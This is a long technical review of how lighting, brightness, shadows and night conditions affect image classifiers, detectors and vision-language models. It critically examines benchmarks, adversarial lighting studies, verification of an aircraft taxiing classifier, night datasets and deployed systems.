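A flat picture can't reproduce most of what light does to a solid object. In a printed photograph of a dog in the sun, the bright back and the shadow under the belly are fixed. Moving a lamp to the left brightens one side of the paper but doesn't change the dog's shading. The six lighting conditions in ImageNet-ES Diverse therefore test uneven brightness across a sheet, but not a change in the direction of light on the object. Baek and colleagues acknowledge in the first study that a display doesn't capture how real objects interact with light.

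Each of the two ImageNet-ES datasets also comes from one camera model and one lens, and the gap between the released prints and Yuan and colleagues' versions suggests that such details can affect results. Using 200 classes instead of 1,000 makes the task easier. ResNet-50 scores about 76% on the full ImageNet validation set, ten points less than on these originals, so losses here are not directly comparable with those on ImageNet-C.

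Yuan and colleagues ran a small test with solid objects. They photographed four scale replicas (a dog, two cars and a frog) in weak reflected light, with light from the front, and with strong light from behind, which gave twelve cases. With auto exposure, ResNet-50 classified 50% of the cases correctly, and SwinV2-S, a small version of SwinV2, classified 75% correctly. In every case, ResNet-50 was right with at least one of the 288 manual settings, but with so many attempts some could be right by chance. Twelve cases are too few to estimate the effect of backlighting.

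*OLATverse* (2025) is a much larger collection, with about 9 million images of 765 real objects taken with 35 cameras and 331 individually controlled lamps. Its makers built it to help software recover an object's shape and material and show it under new light. Researchers could also use it to test a classifier on one object from one viewpoint while changing only the direction of the light, which none of the experiments with ImageNet pictures allows.

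## Rendered scenes, cast shadows and searches for the worst lighting

Photographing a solid object under hundreds of lamps takes a purpose-built studio, but a computer can produce the same range of lighting from one 3D model. A renderer is a program that takes a description of a scene (shapes, materials, lights and a camera) and calculates the picture the camera would record. Researchers can change one light and keep everything else the same. Moving the light from the front of a mug to its side shifts the shading and the handle's shadow, enlarging the light softens the shadow's edge, and tinting the light changes the mug's colour in the picture.

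A classifier trained on photographs may fail on rendered images for reasons unrelated to light. In *Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing*, Ruiz, Bargal and colleagues (2022) rendered 92 everyday objects in a kitchen under 27 lighting environments, ranging from dark to overexposed and including coloured sunlight and moonlight. ConvNeXt-T, a small modern convolutional network, has 82.1% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet but scored 24.7% on these renders. Much of the drop probably comes from odd viewpoints, small objects and obstructions, which the dataset deliberately includes.

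To separate such causes, Ruiz and colleagues count only the scenes that a classifier gets right under an easy reference condition $\tilde\theta$, and then measure how many of those answers survive a change to another condition $\theta$:

$$C(\theta)=\frac{\text{scenes labelled correctly under both }\tilde\theta\text{ and }\theta}{\text{scenes labelled correctly under }\tilde\theta}$$

For example, if a classifier recognises 60 of 100 rendered mugs in soft frontal light and 45 of those 60 in light from the side, $C$ is 75%. The 40 mugs it missed in frontal light don't count. Ruiz and colleagues applied the measure to pose, size, viewpoint and obstruction, and varied the lighting only to make the scenes more diverse. Grouping the same images by lighting environment would give a value of $C$ for changes in lighting.

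*PUG* (2023), from Meta's research laboratory, includes a benchmark that isolates the effect of light. The researchers rendered the scenes in PUG: ImageNet with a video-game engine and changed one property at a time, such as the pose, background, texture or light. The light has seven intensities, and a difference in accuracy between two of them can't come from the pose or background. The light settings differ only in strength, so they test dim and bright light but not light from the side.

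### When an unusual pose hides the effect of light

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, tested Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier from Google, on renders of 3D models of 30 objects found in traffic, such as a school bus and a traffic light. Inception-v3 labelled 83.2% of the renders correctly when the objects were shown in views common in photographs. They then rendered each object in bright, medium and dark light at random positions and rotations, often upside down or very close to the camera. For the median object, accuracy fell to 3.09%.

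Lighting made little difference to this result. Alcorn and colleagues calculated the largest gap between each object's accuracies in the three lighting settings, and the median gap was 2.29 percentage points. They conclude that accuracy is low in any light, which is enough for a study of pose. But the small gap is poor evidence that lighting doesn't affect accuracy, because the strange poses had already reduced accuracy to almost zero. The gap is also large relative to the accuracy of 3.09%. For example, an object with accuracies of 2%, 3% and 4.3% would have a gap of 2.3 points, but the classifier would recognise it about twice as often in the best light as in the worst.

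Many of the wrong labels also changed with the lighting. Alcorn and colleagues listed the 50 most frequent labels for each object in each of the three lighting settings. They then divided the number of labels common to all three lists by the number that appeared on any of them. The median was 47.1%, which corresponds to between 29 and 36 shared labels out of 50.

The lamp was white and pointed straight down in every setting, so the experiment didn't test the direction or colour of the light. Going from medium to dark halved both the lamp and the surrounding light, which is much like applying a brightness factor to the object alone. A better test would have varied the light over the ordinary views, where Inception-v3 started at 83% accuracy.

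### Rendered people by day and at midnight

The benchmark *SynDORBench* (Yee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of strange poses by giving models an easier task, which is to decide whether a person is visible in an image. The researchers placed one human figure in a desert, in a field or on a ship wharf, and rendered it with the 3D program Blender from 5.4, 10.8 and 23 metres. They changed the sun's height and compass direction to make the morning, noon and evening images, and used a midnight setting with extremely low light for the night images. They made a third set by processing dark renders as a night-vision camera might, amplifying the signal, removing noise and raising local contrast. The table gives accuracy averaged over the three distances for some of the 18 models.

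| Model | Day | Midnight | Processed as night vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11x | 78.0% | 54.7% | 56.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.5% | 64.3% | 76.4% |
| InternVL3-8B | 92.8% | 68.4% | 79.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 97.8% | 78.7% | 74.7% |
| Gemma-3n-E4B | 99.5% | 78.8% | 83.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 100.0% | 86.3% | 86.9% |

YOLO11x is a detector, a network that locates objects and draws boxes around them. The others are vision-language models with up to about 8 billion parameters. All of them scored 14 to 25 points lower at midnight. Night-vision processing helped most of them but made Qwen2.5-VL-7B worse.

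The fall from day to midnight mixes the effect of darkness with a change in how the correct answers were set. Every scene contains a person, so by day the right answer is "yes". At midnight, it depends on whether a human viewer could make the figure out. Annotators judged 2,000 images, and a statistical model trained on their judgements labelled the rest. The model matched the annotators about 90% of the time. A distant figure may therefore count as invisible, making "no" the right answer. This probably explains why Gemma-3n-E4B did better at midnight from 23 metres (81.7%) than from 5.4 metres (76.5%).

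Gemma-3-4B's lead at midnight is misleading for a similar reason. Its macro-F1, a score that gives the "yes" and "no" cases equal weight, was 52.4%, about what a model would get by answering "yes" almost every time. The description of how the midnight images were rendered also covers lamps and lenses but doesn't mention simulated photon noise, so the images may be easier than real night photographs.

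### Errors inside the training lighting

In all the experiments so far, the test lighting may have been rare or absent in the training images. Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) ruled this out in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution* by choosing the training lighting themselves. They took 40 3D models in each of 11 categories and rendered each model 1,000 times to make roughly half a million training images. They gave all the objects the same matt material and kept the background constant.

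Each scene had one to four lights, and 11 numbers described each light: three for its position, three for the point it faced, two for its height and width, and three for its colour. Madan and colleagues drew these numbers and the camera settings at random from fixed ranges. They used the same ranges for the test scenes, so the training and test lighting had the same distribution. A second test set used new 3D models from the same categories.

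Next, they searched for lighting that caused errors. The program started from a test image that the network had labelled correctly and rendered versions with slightly different lighting. It kept the versions that most reduced the probability of the correct class and varied those again, for up to 15 rounds. The object and camera did not move, and the lights stayed within the ranges used in training. The table gives the results for seven networks.

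| Network | Accuracy, familiar objects | Accuracy, new objects | Correct images with an error found nearby | Average change in lighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 75% | 70% | 42% | 6.5% |
| ResNet18, pretrained | 76% | 70% | 36% | 5.4% |
| Anti-aliased network | 82% | 74% | 40% | 7.0% |
| Truly shift-invariant network | 80% | 72% | 25% | 6.7% |
| ViT | 58% | 59% | 65% | 4.6% |
| DeiT | 63% | 64% | 51% | 4.5% |
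| DeiT, distilled | 64% | 65% | 55% | 4.5% |

ResNet18 is a smaller network in the same family as ResNet-50. The anti-aliased and shift-invariant networks are convolutional and are designed to keep their output stable when an object moves within the image. DeiT is a vision transformer designed to need less training data than ViT, and its distilled version also learns from another network's outputs.

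The search found a nearby error for 42% of the images that ResNet18 had classified correctly and 65% of those that ViT had. A stricter score multiplies each model's accuracy on familiar objects by the share of its correctly classified images for which the search found no error. This score was about 44% for ResNet18 and 20% for ViT. Searches that moved the camera but not the lights found more errors, 71% for ResNet18 and 85% for ViT.

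Overall brightness probably played a small part in these errors, because Madan and colleagues rescaled every image to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before passing it to the network, which largely cancels a uniform change in brightness. The remaining lighting differences were in the direction, size, colour and balance of the lights. They also looked for lighting or camera conditions where mistakes were concentrated but found no clear pattern, so there was no obvious kind of lighting for an operator to avoid.

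Each search rate is an average over only 200 images per network (ten runs of 20), so chance alone could shift it by about 7 points either way. The difference between ResNet18 and ViT is well outside that margin, but the differences among ResNet18, its pretrained version and the anti-aliased network are not.

### Is distribution shift the only cause?

Madan and colleagues trained networks on images covering the whole range of lighting, searched within that same range, and still found errors close to many correct answers. This result contradicts the strong form of a common explanation for lighting errors, which is that they come from light missing from the training images and should disappear once those images cover every kind of light the network will encounter.

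Madan and colleagues explain this by arguing that most points in a space with many dimensions lie close to a boundary between classes, so a network that draws the boundary slightly wrong can be right on nearly all random tests and still have mistakes near most of them. In a simpler experiment, networks learned to tell apart two groups of random points, each filling its own box. The networks were over 99% accurate on new random points, but the search found an error near almost every point until the training set became very large. Going from 20 to 100 dimensions raised the amount of training data needed for stability almost a hundredfold.

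A calculation shows how strongly this depends on the number of dimensions. The chance that a random point in a box avoids the outer 10% of the range in every one of $d$ dimensions is

$$0.9^{d}.$$

With 100 dimensions, only about 0.003% of points lie away from the faces of the box. The share is 31% for one light, described by 11 numbers, and 1% for four lights, described by 44. The argument is therefore much weaker for a scene with a single lamp. The boundary between "chair" and "table" is also not the face of a box, and Madan and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't map it for their images as they had for the random points.

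A sceptic could reply that the search merely finds the worst case for networks that weren't very good. If a program tries $K$ independent variations and the network errs on a share $p$ of them, the chance of at least one error is

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

With $p=0.5\%$ and $K=100$, this is 39%, close to the rate for ResNet18. The formula gives only a rough estimate, because real variations of one scene aren't independent and the search is guided. Still, a network that errs on a quarter of all images could easily err on one in 200 close variations of an image it got right. The table also supports the sceptic, because the three least accurate networks had the three highest search rates. A network with 98% accuracy on the same renders might make far fewer errors on close variations, but the experiment didn't include one.

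It is also unclear how large the lighting changes looked, because the visible effect of an average change of 6.5% depends on where the lamp is. As a rough guide, the position coordinates run from −8 to 8, so 6.5% of that range is about one unit. Moving a lamp sideways by one unit changes the direction of its light by about 7 degrees if it is 8 units from the object, but by 45 degrees if it is 1 unit away. Madan and colleagues call the changes subtle but report no test of whether people could still name the objects.

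Their result doesn't need a high search rate, however. Even a few errors inside the training range would show that covering the range is not enough, so 25% to 65% is more than sufficient. Each image that a search returns is one that the training process could have produced, although the collection could still be called a distribution shift because it contains many more mistakes than a random sample. Sampling more lighting would fix the errors only if the samples were dense enough to correct the boundary near each error.

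### Shadows, projected light and relit photographs

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model err. Most research uses faint patterns of pixel changes, but light and shadow are harder to recognise as tampering because they occur everywhere. In *Shadows can be Dangerous*, Zhong and colleagues (2022) found that a chosen shadow can make a classifier misread a road sign that people still read correctly. *Time Traveling to Defend Against Adversarial Example Attacks in Image Classification* (2024) extended the test to Street View photographs, where signs appear at many angles, using a classifier of American road signs.

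These tests use the most harmful shadow for each sign, so they don't measure how often the shadow of a passing lorry or a tree would cause the same mistake.

Strong light can lower a classifier's scores even when nobody has searched for a harmful pattern. In *Projecting Trouble* (2018), researchers projected light into a scene in front of a web camera and recorded the output of a small ten-class classifier. Plain white light reduced the average score for "airplane" from 1.000 to 0.151. Random patterns reduced it to 0.113 and patterns chosen by a search reduced it to 0.133, so the search did no better than chance in that case. Four other classes, including automobiles and ships, kept scores of about 100% under every pattern. Before the researchers stabilised the room lighting, moving or turning the objects also changed the results considerably, which suggests that the classifier was fragile.

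Later studies tested vision-language models. In *When Lighting Deceives*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) used software to change the apparent lighting of ordinary photographs, either at random or in ways chosen to mislead the models. GPT-4, a large language model, scored how well each caption matched the picture. LLaVA-1.5 scored 78.6% on the original photographs, 69.0% with random lighting and 63.7% with the worst lighting found. OpenFlamingo scored 70.2%, 66.4% and 53.9%, respectively.

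Random lighting therefore accounts for nearly two thirds of LLaVA-1.5's worst-case loss but only about a quarter of OpenFlamingo's. No fixed rule converts a worst-case score into an average one, and models may rank differently on the two. Part of the loss with random lighting may also come from changes other than lighting, because software that relights a photograph has to estimate the shape of the scene and can alter other details.

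*Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of lighting change on the same 300 photographs, ten from each of 30 categories. Four versions of CLIP had to choose the right name for each photograph from a list of 80. For every kind of change, a program searched for the most harmful version. The table gives top-1 accuracy.

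| Lighting change | OpenCLIP | MetaCLIP | EVA-CLIP | OpenAI CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 98% | 98% | 93% |
| Spot of natural light | 94% | 97% | 97% | 93% |
| Cast shadow | 84% | 82% | 95% | 79% |
| Relit photograph | 46% | 64% | 84% | 51% |
| Patch of coloured light | 29% | 23% | 36% | 11% |

Even the worst shadows lowered these models' accuracy by only 3 to 16 points. By comparison, doubling every pixel value lowered ResNet50's accuracy by about 14 points on average in the sweep by Hu and colleagues. Relighting and coloured patches lowered accuracy much more. A coloured patch blends one flat colour into part of the picture, which also hides some of the object, so not all of its effect comes from the change in lighting.

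The changes reduced performance more on answering questions about a picture than on captioning it. LLaVA-1.5 answered 68% of questions correctly on the original images, 67% on those with a cast shadow, 48% on relit photographs and 24% on those with the coloured patch. Zhao and colleagues had chosen the images to mislead the model's image encoder, without using the questions, so the errors carried over from one task to another.

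Zhao and colleagues also shone coloured light on real objects and filmed them with a phone on a tripod. The models made similar mistakes, such as calling a backpack a vase, but their ranking changed. EVA-CLIP had withstood the edited photographs best but was among the models that real light misled more often, while OpenAI CLIP had done worst on the edited photographs and was misled less often by real light. The clips are selected cases in which the light fooled a model, so they can't give an overall failure rate. They do suggest that digital lighting tests are a poor guide to which model would be most reliable under real lighting.

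### Proving that brightness can't change the label

A failed search doesn't prove that an image is safe, because the program may have missed a harmful setting. Formal verification aims to prove that no input in a given range can change the output. This is possible for networks built from ReLU units because they are piecewise linear, meaning that every class score is a linear function of the input as long as no unit switches on or off.

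Suppose a program adds a number $b$ to every pixel, and the correct class leads its nearest rival by

$$m(b)=0.2-2\max(0,\,b-0.1).$$

For shifts of up to 0.15 in either direction, the smallest lead is 0.1, at $b=0.15$, so the label can't change anywhere in that range, even at untested values. If the range extends to 0.25, the lead is −0.1 at $b=0.25$, and the verifier returns that shift as a counterexample. A real network has thousands of ReLU units, so the verifier has to rule out far more combinations of "on" and "off".

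*Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to an Airbus prototype network that sorts 32-by-32-pixel greyscale images into aircraft, vehicle, person or nothing. The network labelled 1,145 of 1,342 test images (85.3%) correctly. To test the effect of brightness, the researchers added an extra input, $b$, that feeds equally into every pixel, and used the verifier to check whether any value of $b$ within a range could change the label.

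The analysis finished within the time limit for 1,097 of the correctly labelled images. With pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, the verifier proved that 1,073 of them (98%) keep their label under any shift of up to 0.1, and 958 (87%) under any shift of up to 0.5. For the rest, it found a shift that changes the label. At least 71% of the whole test set is therefore correctly labelled and provably stable under shifts of up to 0.5.

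A shift of 0.5 sounds extreme, but the definition of brightness makes it milder than it looks. Adding the same number to every pixel preserves all the differences between pixels, whereas dimming the light shrinks them. The definition also leaves out clipping. Elboher and colleagues give 0.2585 as the average pixel value, so subtracting 0.5 would make most pixels negative. A real image file would store those as 0 and lose the object, but the verifier works with the negative numbers, in which the object is still intact. Clipping could be included, because two ReLU units can express it:

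$$\mathrm{clip}(x)=\max(0,x)-\max(0,x-1).$$

The contrast test in the same study is closer to a change in light. It multiplies each pixel's distance from a fixed value $\mu$ by a factor $c$:

$$x'=\mu+c\,(x-\mu).$$

With $\mu=0$, this would be exactly a brightness factor. Elboher and colleagues set $\mu$ to the average pixel value, and the verifier proved that 839 of 1,145 images (73%) keep their label for every $c$ between 0.5 and 1.5. When they widened the range to between 0.1 and 1.9, it proved this for 241 images (21%).

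Noise gave much worse results. When every pixel could change independently by up to 0.05, the verifier proved only 235 of the 1,097 images stable, found counterexamples for 325 and left the rest undecided. Elboher and colleagues conclude that the network is far more vulnerable to noise than to brightness. But the comparison is uneven, because a brightness shift has one adjustable number and the noise has 1,024, which can be set to the most damaging combination. Random sensor noise would almost never produce that combination.

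Verification is also slow. The researchers allowed more than six hours for one query and 80 hours for one image, even though they skipped 59% of the queries by reasoning that an image proven stable over a wide range is also stable over any narrower one. A standard 224-by-224-pixel colour image from ImageNet has about 147 times as many input values as a runway image, and the networks that classify it are much larger. The proofs also apply only to the images the verifier started from, and an aircraft's camera would record new images on every taxiway. Airbus doesn't plan to use this version of the network in its products.

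## Night images and systems in use

Classifiers are usually less accurate on night photographs, but these differ from daytime ones in subject, colour, sharpness and camera processing as well as in brightness. Reports on systems in use also describe failures that accuracy scores don't count, such as images that a program refuses to process.

### Ten classes by day and by night

CODaN (Common Objects Day and Night) is a 2021 dataset for testing whether a classifier trained on daytime photographs still works at night. *From Enhancement to Understanding* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes it as having ten classes, with 10,000 training photographs, all taken in daytime, and 2,500 test photographs each for day and night.

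Otsuka, Shoji and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy of 81.2% by day and 50.1% at night in *IA-CLAHE*, an NEC study of contrast enhancement. Random guessing would score 10% on this task. Wang and colleagues measured 53.2% at night with a ResNet-18, so here too a difference of a few points between research groups means little.

Methods designed to close the gap between day and night scores have raised the night score to 60.3% in tests by Otsuka and colleagues, 60.9% in tests by Wang and colleagues, and more than 64% in *Similarity Min-Max* (2023), which adapts the classifier as well as the images. All three are still far below the daytime score.

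### Training in the dark

The other common test set is ExDark. Loh and Chan assembled it because large public datasets contain so few dark photographs (*Getting to Know Low-light Images with The Exclusively Dark Dataset*, 2018). They counted only 38 low-light images in ImageNet's validation set, so most of the 515 images that the ImageNet-X annotators marked as darker were probably only somewhat dark.

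ExDark has 7,363 photographs in 12 classes, including bicycles, boats, cats and people. Most come from websites and search engines, and the rest from other datasets, films and the researchers' own cameras. Loh and Chan sorted them into ten types of lighting, such as twilight, bright windows, rooms lit by a screen and scenes with hardly any visible detail. One type consists of daytime photographs of objects in shadow.

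They then took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and trained it further on different mixtures of dark photographs from ExDark and bright ones from Microsoft COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes. The table gives its accuracy on new photographs of both kinds.

| Photographs used for further training | Bright test photographs | Dark test photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800, all bright | 62.8% | 43.2% |
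| 4,800, one in ten dark | 63.3% | 48.9% |
| 4,800, half dark | 61.2% | 58.5% |
| 4,800, all dark | 46.3% | 62.6% |
| 2,400, all dark | 40.5% | 55.5% |
| 9,600, half dark | 63.3% | 63.7% |

The network trained on bright photographs scored 20 points lower on dark ones, and the network trained on dark photographs scored 16 points lower on bright ones. Training on dark photographs raised accuracy on them to 62.6%, so they must still contain information needed to recognise the objects. Most of the loss in this experiment therefore comes from the mismatch between training and test images.

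A single network trained on 4,800 bright and 4,800 dark photographs matched or slightly beat networks trained on 4,800 of one kind. Loh and Chan conclude that bright and dark images need separate models, because a network trained on a half-and-half mixture of 4,800 photographs did slightly worse on each kind than a network trained on that kind alone. But that mixture contained only half as many photographs of each kind. Adding 2,400 bright photographs to 2,400 dark ones raised accuracy on dark photographs from 55.5% to 58.5%.

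*Low-Light Enhancement Effect on Classification and Detection* (2024) also suggests that low brightness is not a serious obstacle in itself. Classifiers trained on several sets of dark images did about equally well with the original images and brightened copies. Because brightening leaves the scene unchanged, this comparison comes closer to isolating brightness than a comparison between two photo collections.

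### What else changes at night

CODaN's day and night photographs show different scenes, and so do the photographs in COCO and ExDark. Loh and Chan note that COCO contains many small, partly hidden objects, while ExDark mostly shows whole ones. Apart from their lighting, the dark photographs may therefore be easier to classify, and the two specialist networks could have scored equally even if darkness removed some information.

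Scores on the same photographs also depend heavily on the classifier's training. In *EnlightenGAN* (2019), a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet classified 22.0% of the ExDark test photographs correctly. Loh and Chan trained a ResNet-50 further on bright photographs of the 12 classes, and it scored 43.2% without training on any ExDark photographs. The 22% therefore does not measure how much darkness reduces the accuracy of a network that scores 76% on ImageNet.

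Night also adds light sources to the scene, such as lit lamps. Loh and Chan mapped the parts of each image that produced the strongest signals in the network's last convolutional layer. In many dark photographs that the network misclassified, these were the brightest areas, such as lamps, rather than the object. In bright photographs, the usual cause of error was a second object. The maps are selected examples, with no count of how often each pattern occurred, but they suggest a problem with the contents of the scene, because a headlamp remains the brightest thing in a photograph even after software brightens it.

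The network's internal signals also differed between bright and dark photographs, even though it had trained on equal numbers of both. The two kinds formed separate regions when plotted with t-SNE, which places images with similar signals close together on a flat map. Loh and Chan take this as a sign that low light deeply alters an object's features. However, every bright photograph came from COCO and every dark one from ExDark, so the split could equally reflect the dataset. Very dark, strongly lit and twilight photographs also tended to form groups within ExDark, which is stronger evidence, although twilight scenes differ from the others in subject as well as light.

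Photon noise and high ISO settings also contribute, but removing noise with software helped little. Loh and Chan tested this on four older programs that propose where objects might be without naming them. After noise removal, the share of objects found rose from 53% to 55% for the best program and fell from 34% to 31% for another. The noise filter left blocky artefacts, so the test can't show how much of the difficulty the noise caused.

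On CODaN, the best version of the method by Otsuka and colleagues recovered 10 of the 31 points of accuracy lost at night. It applies a single tone curve to the whole photograph, which brightens dark tones but doesn't remove noise, sharpen blur or change the scene. This suggests that brightness and contrast account for roughly a third of the loss, though a better curve might recover more. The rest of the loss includes the effects of noise, blur, colour, uneven light and differences in subject, which the experiment doesn't separate.

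In the closest controlled test, by Yuan and colleagues, accuracy on large prints fell by only a few points when auto exposure could compensate for a dim lamp. Much of the 31-point loss on CODaN may therefore have causes other than weaker light.

### Face pairs matched by brightness

When researchers can't control the light, they can select existing photographs of similar brightness. Pangelinan, Bezold and colleagues (2025) did this in *Lights, Camera, Matching* to investigate a difference in face recognition between two demographic groups. The task was verification, in which a program decides whether two photographs show the same person. The program computes a similarity score and compares it with a threshold, rather than choosing from a list of classes.

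The photographs were police mugshots of 2,798 women labelled Caucasian and 5,929 labelled African American. The researchers used only pairs that showed the same woman twice, so a higher score was always better. Scores were lower on average for the Caucasian women. The study measures the gap between the two groups with

$$d'=\frac{|\mu_1-\mu_2|}{\sqrt{(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2)/2}}$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the average scores and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the standard deviations. Its published percentages imply a value of about 0.52 for all pairs.

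Pangelinan and colleagues took the median grey value of the skin in each photograph and calculated the difference within each pair. For each Caucasian pair, they looked for an African American pair with the same difference. They then kept only the matches with the smallest differences.

| Pairs kept per group | Average brightness difference | Mean score, Caucasian | Mean score, African American | $d'$ | Reduction in $d'$ |
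|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5.0 | 0.747 | 0.776 | 0.39 | 24.2% |
| 5,000 | 2.4 | 0.749 | 0.776 | 0.36 | 30.4% |
| 2,000 | 1.0 | 0.749 | 0.774 | 0.34 | 35.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.751 | 0.771 | 0.28 | 46.8% |

According to the study's discussion, matching can reduce the gap by "at least" 46.8%, but this is the largest of the ten reductions reported for this method. It applies to about 3% of the Caucasian pairs. With so few pairs, the true reduction could be anywhere from roughly 30% to 64% given sampling error alone, even if all the pairs were independent.

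Part of the narrowing is also not an improvement. Between the sets of 10,000 and 1,000 pairs, the average score fell by 0.005 for African American women and rose by 0.004 for Caucasian women. Both averages were still higher than over all pairs.

Within each matched set, the two groups have the same differences in brightness, so those differences can't explain the remaining gap. But matching doesn't prove that brightness caused the part of the gap that disappeared. Two equally bright mugshots of the same woman are more likely to come from the same room, camera and year, and she will then also have the same hairstyle and be nearly the same age. Selecting pairs by brightness therefore also selects for these other similarities. An experiment could isolate the effect of brightness by photographing each woman twice in one session and changing only the lamp.

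The method also ignores how bright the photographs are, so two badly overexposed photographs of one woman count as a perfect match even though clipping has erased detail from both. Pangelinan and colleagues found that 40% of the photographs of Caucasian women with a single peak in their skin values had lost facial detail to overexposure, with at least a quarter of the skin pixels nearly white. In a second experiment, they excluded pairs containing a single-peaked photograph, which reduced the gap by up to 57.6%.

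Neither experiment measured how often the program would accept the wrong person. Pangelinan and colleagues cite their earlier finding that two different people are more likely to be mistaken for the same person when both photographs are too dark or both are too bright. If the lighting in a pair is similar but poor, the program could therefore reject the right person less often but accept the wrong person more often.

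### Rejected eye photographs in Thai clinics

Poor lighting can also stop a system from giving a result. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues studied a Google classifier in use at 11 clinics in Thailand. The classifier checked photographs of the retina for diabetic damage that can lead to blindness. In the first six months, nurses put 1,838 images through the system, and it rejected 393 (21%) as too poor to grade.

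Room lighting was one of the reasons. The camera photographs the back of the eye through the pupil, which widens in the dark and narrows in bright light, so photographs come out too dark if the room is too bright. Only two of the 11 clinics had a dedicated screening room that staff could darken.

The 393 rejections include images with any quality problem, such as blur, so they can't all be attributed to lighting. Google's developers had set a strict quality standard to keep the system from grading images it might misread, so the rejections aren't wrong diagnoses. Nurses had to retake photographs, and patients might have to travel to a specialist even when a nurse could see nothing wrong in the image. A study that reported accuracy only on the graded images would have left out a fifth of the total.

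### Missing pellets and blinding sun

*Image-Based Method for Measuring and Classification of Iron Ore Pellets* (Solomko, Kartashev and colleagues, 2025) describes a factory system that uses a trained network to outline each pellet in a camera image and sort it into one of four classes, such as well-formed pellets and lumps of several stuck together. On held-out images, precision and recall were both about 98%, so few detections were wrong and few pellets were missed.

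When the researchers changed the images' brightness, the network's predictions became much worse, and in some cases it detected no pellets at all. They don't report how large the changes were or how often this happened, so the result shows only that such a failure is possible. The original training varied the images' blur and colour but not their brightness, which may explain the sensitivity. The researchers also made the changes in software, so the test doesn't show how the system responds when a lamp in the factory fails.

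An ordinary classifier always returns a label, but an object detector reports only objects whose scores pass a threshold, so it can return nothing. An operator can easily notice an empty result. A moderate change in light could do more harm if the detector missed only the darker or less distinct pellets, because the plant would then receive a plausible but wrong estimate of the mixture.

Glare can hide an object on the road from a car's camera for a few seconds. In October 2024 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an inquiry into Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving, after four reported crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. The inquiry covered about 2.4 million vehicles. In March 2026 the agency expanded it to about 3.2 million and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, the stage that can precede a recall. One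 of the agency's concerns is whether the software detects a degraded camera image and warns the driver in time. Crash reports can't provide an error rate, because nobody has counted the drives through similar glare that ended safely. Crashes in fog or dust also don't isolate the effect of lighting, because both block the view in any light.

### The network that learned the weather

In all these cases, a change in light disturbs a network that otherwise recognises the right objects. A network could also learn to use the light itself as a cue. According to a popular story in machine learning, the US Army trained a network to find camouflaged tanks among trees. The network did perfectly on test photographs but failed in the field. Somebody noticed that the photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and those without tanks on sunny days, so the network had learned to tell dark pictures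 from bright ones.

A classifier could separate the tank photographs from the others by brightness alone. If every tank photograph has an average pixel value below 120 and every other photograph is above it, a single threshold separates them without error. The threshold would also score perfectly on held-out photographs from the same days, so the usual test would not reveal the mistake. If tanks then appear equally often in sun and cloud, the threshold is right half the time, and if tanks appear only in sun and empty woods only under cloud, it is always wrong.

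There is no good evidence that the tank story is true. Gwern Branwen collected many versions of it in the essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* and found that they differ in the country, the decade and the cue the network supposedly learned, and that none can be traced to a documented failure. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin later said that the story began with a remark he made from the audience at a talk in the 1960s about a network that detected tanks. He had suggested that the network might only have learned to tell bright pictures from dark ones. If so, later tellers turned his conjecture about someone else's network into a result.

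The ExDark experiments offer modest support for the general worry. The network's signals grouped photographs partly by type of lighting, although its only task was to name objects, and Loh and Chan suspect that this interfered with recognition. Boats photographed at twilight and under strong lamps also ended up close together. If most boats in a dataset appear at dusk, a network can gain accuracy by treating dusk as a sign of a boat. A developer can check for this by training a very simple classifier on only the average brightness of each image. If that classifier does better than guessing on new images from the same dataset, brightness and label are linked there, and a larger network could exploit the same link.

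## Whether a system can tell that the lighting has changed

A classifier that fails in the dark does less harm if the system detects the problem and takes another photograph, switches on a lamp or passes the image to a person. The usual tool is an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, which scores each image and rejects it if the score is on the wrong side of a threshold. Researchers designed most detectors to catch unknown classes rather than familiar objects in bad light, which the classifier may still label correctly.

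### How a detector scores an image

The standard baseline is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is the classifier's confidence score. If $l_k$ is the score for class $k$ and there are $C$ classes, then

$$\mathrm{MSP}(x)=\max_k \frac{e^{l_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C}e^{l_j}}.$$

Developers calculate the probability that the classifier gives its top class for each of a set of ordinary images, and usually pick the threshold that accepts 95% of them. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) includes an example with two ImageNet classifiers for which this threshold is 38%. The detector rejects any image whose top class has a lower probability, including 5% of ordinary images.

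ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, also uses the features, meaning the numbers that enter the network's last layer. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, first shift the origin of these features so that the last layer's bias terms disappear. They then find the directions in which the features of the training images vary most. The part of an image's feature vector that lies outside those directions is the residual $r(x)$, and a long residual means an unusual combination of features. A constant $\alpha$ turns its length into the score of an imaginary extra class:

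$$\mathrm{ViM}(x)=\frac{e^{\alpha\lVert r(x)\rVert}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C}e^{l_j}+e^{\alpha\lVert r(x)\rVert}},\qquad \alpha=\frac{\sum_i \max_j l_j(x_i)}{\sum_i \lVert r(x_i)\rVert}$$

The sums in $\alpha$ run over a sample of training images $x_i$, so the extra class's average score on those images equals the average score of the top real class. A high ViM score suggests that an image is unlike the training data, which is the opposite of what a high MSP suggests.

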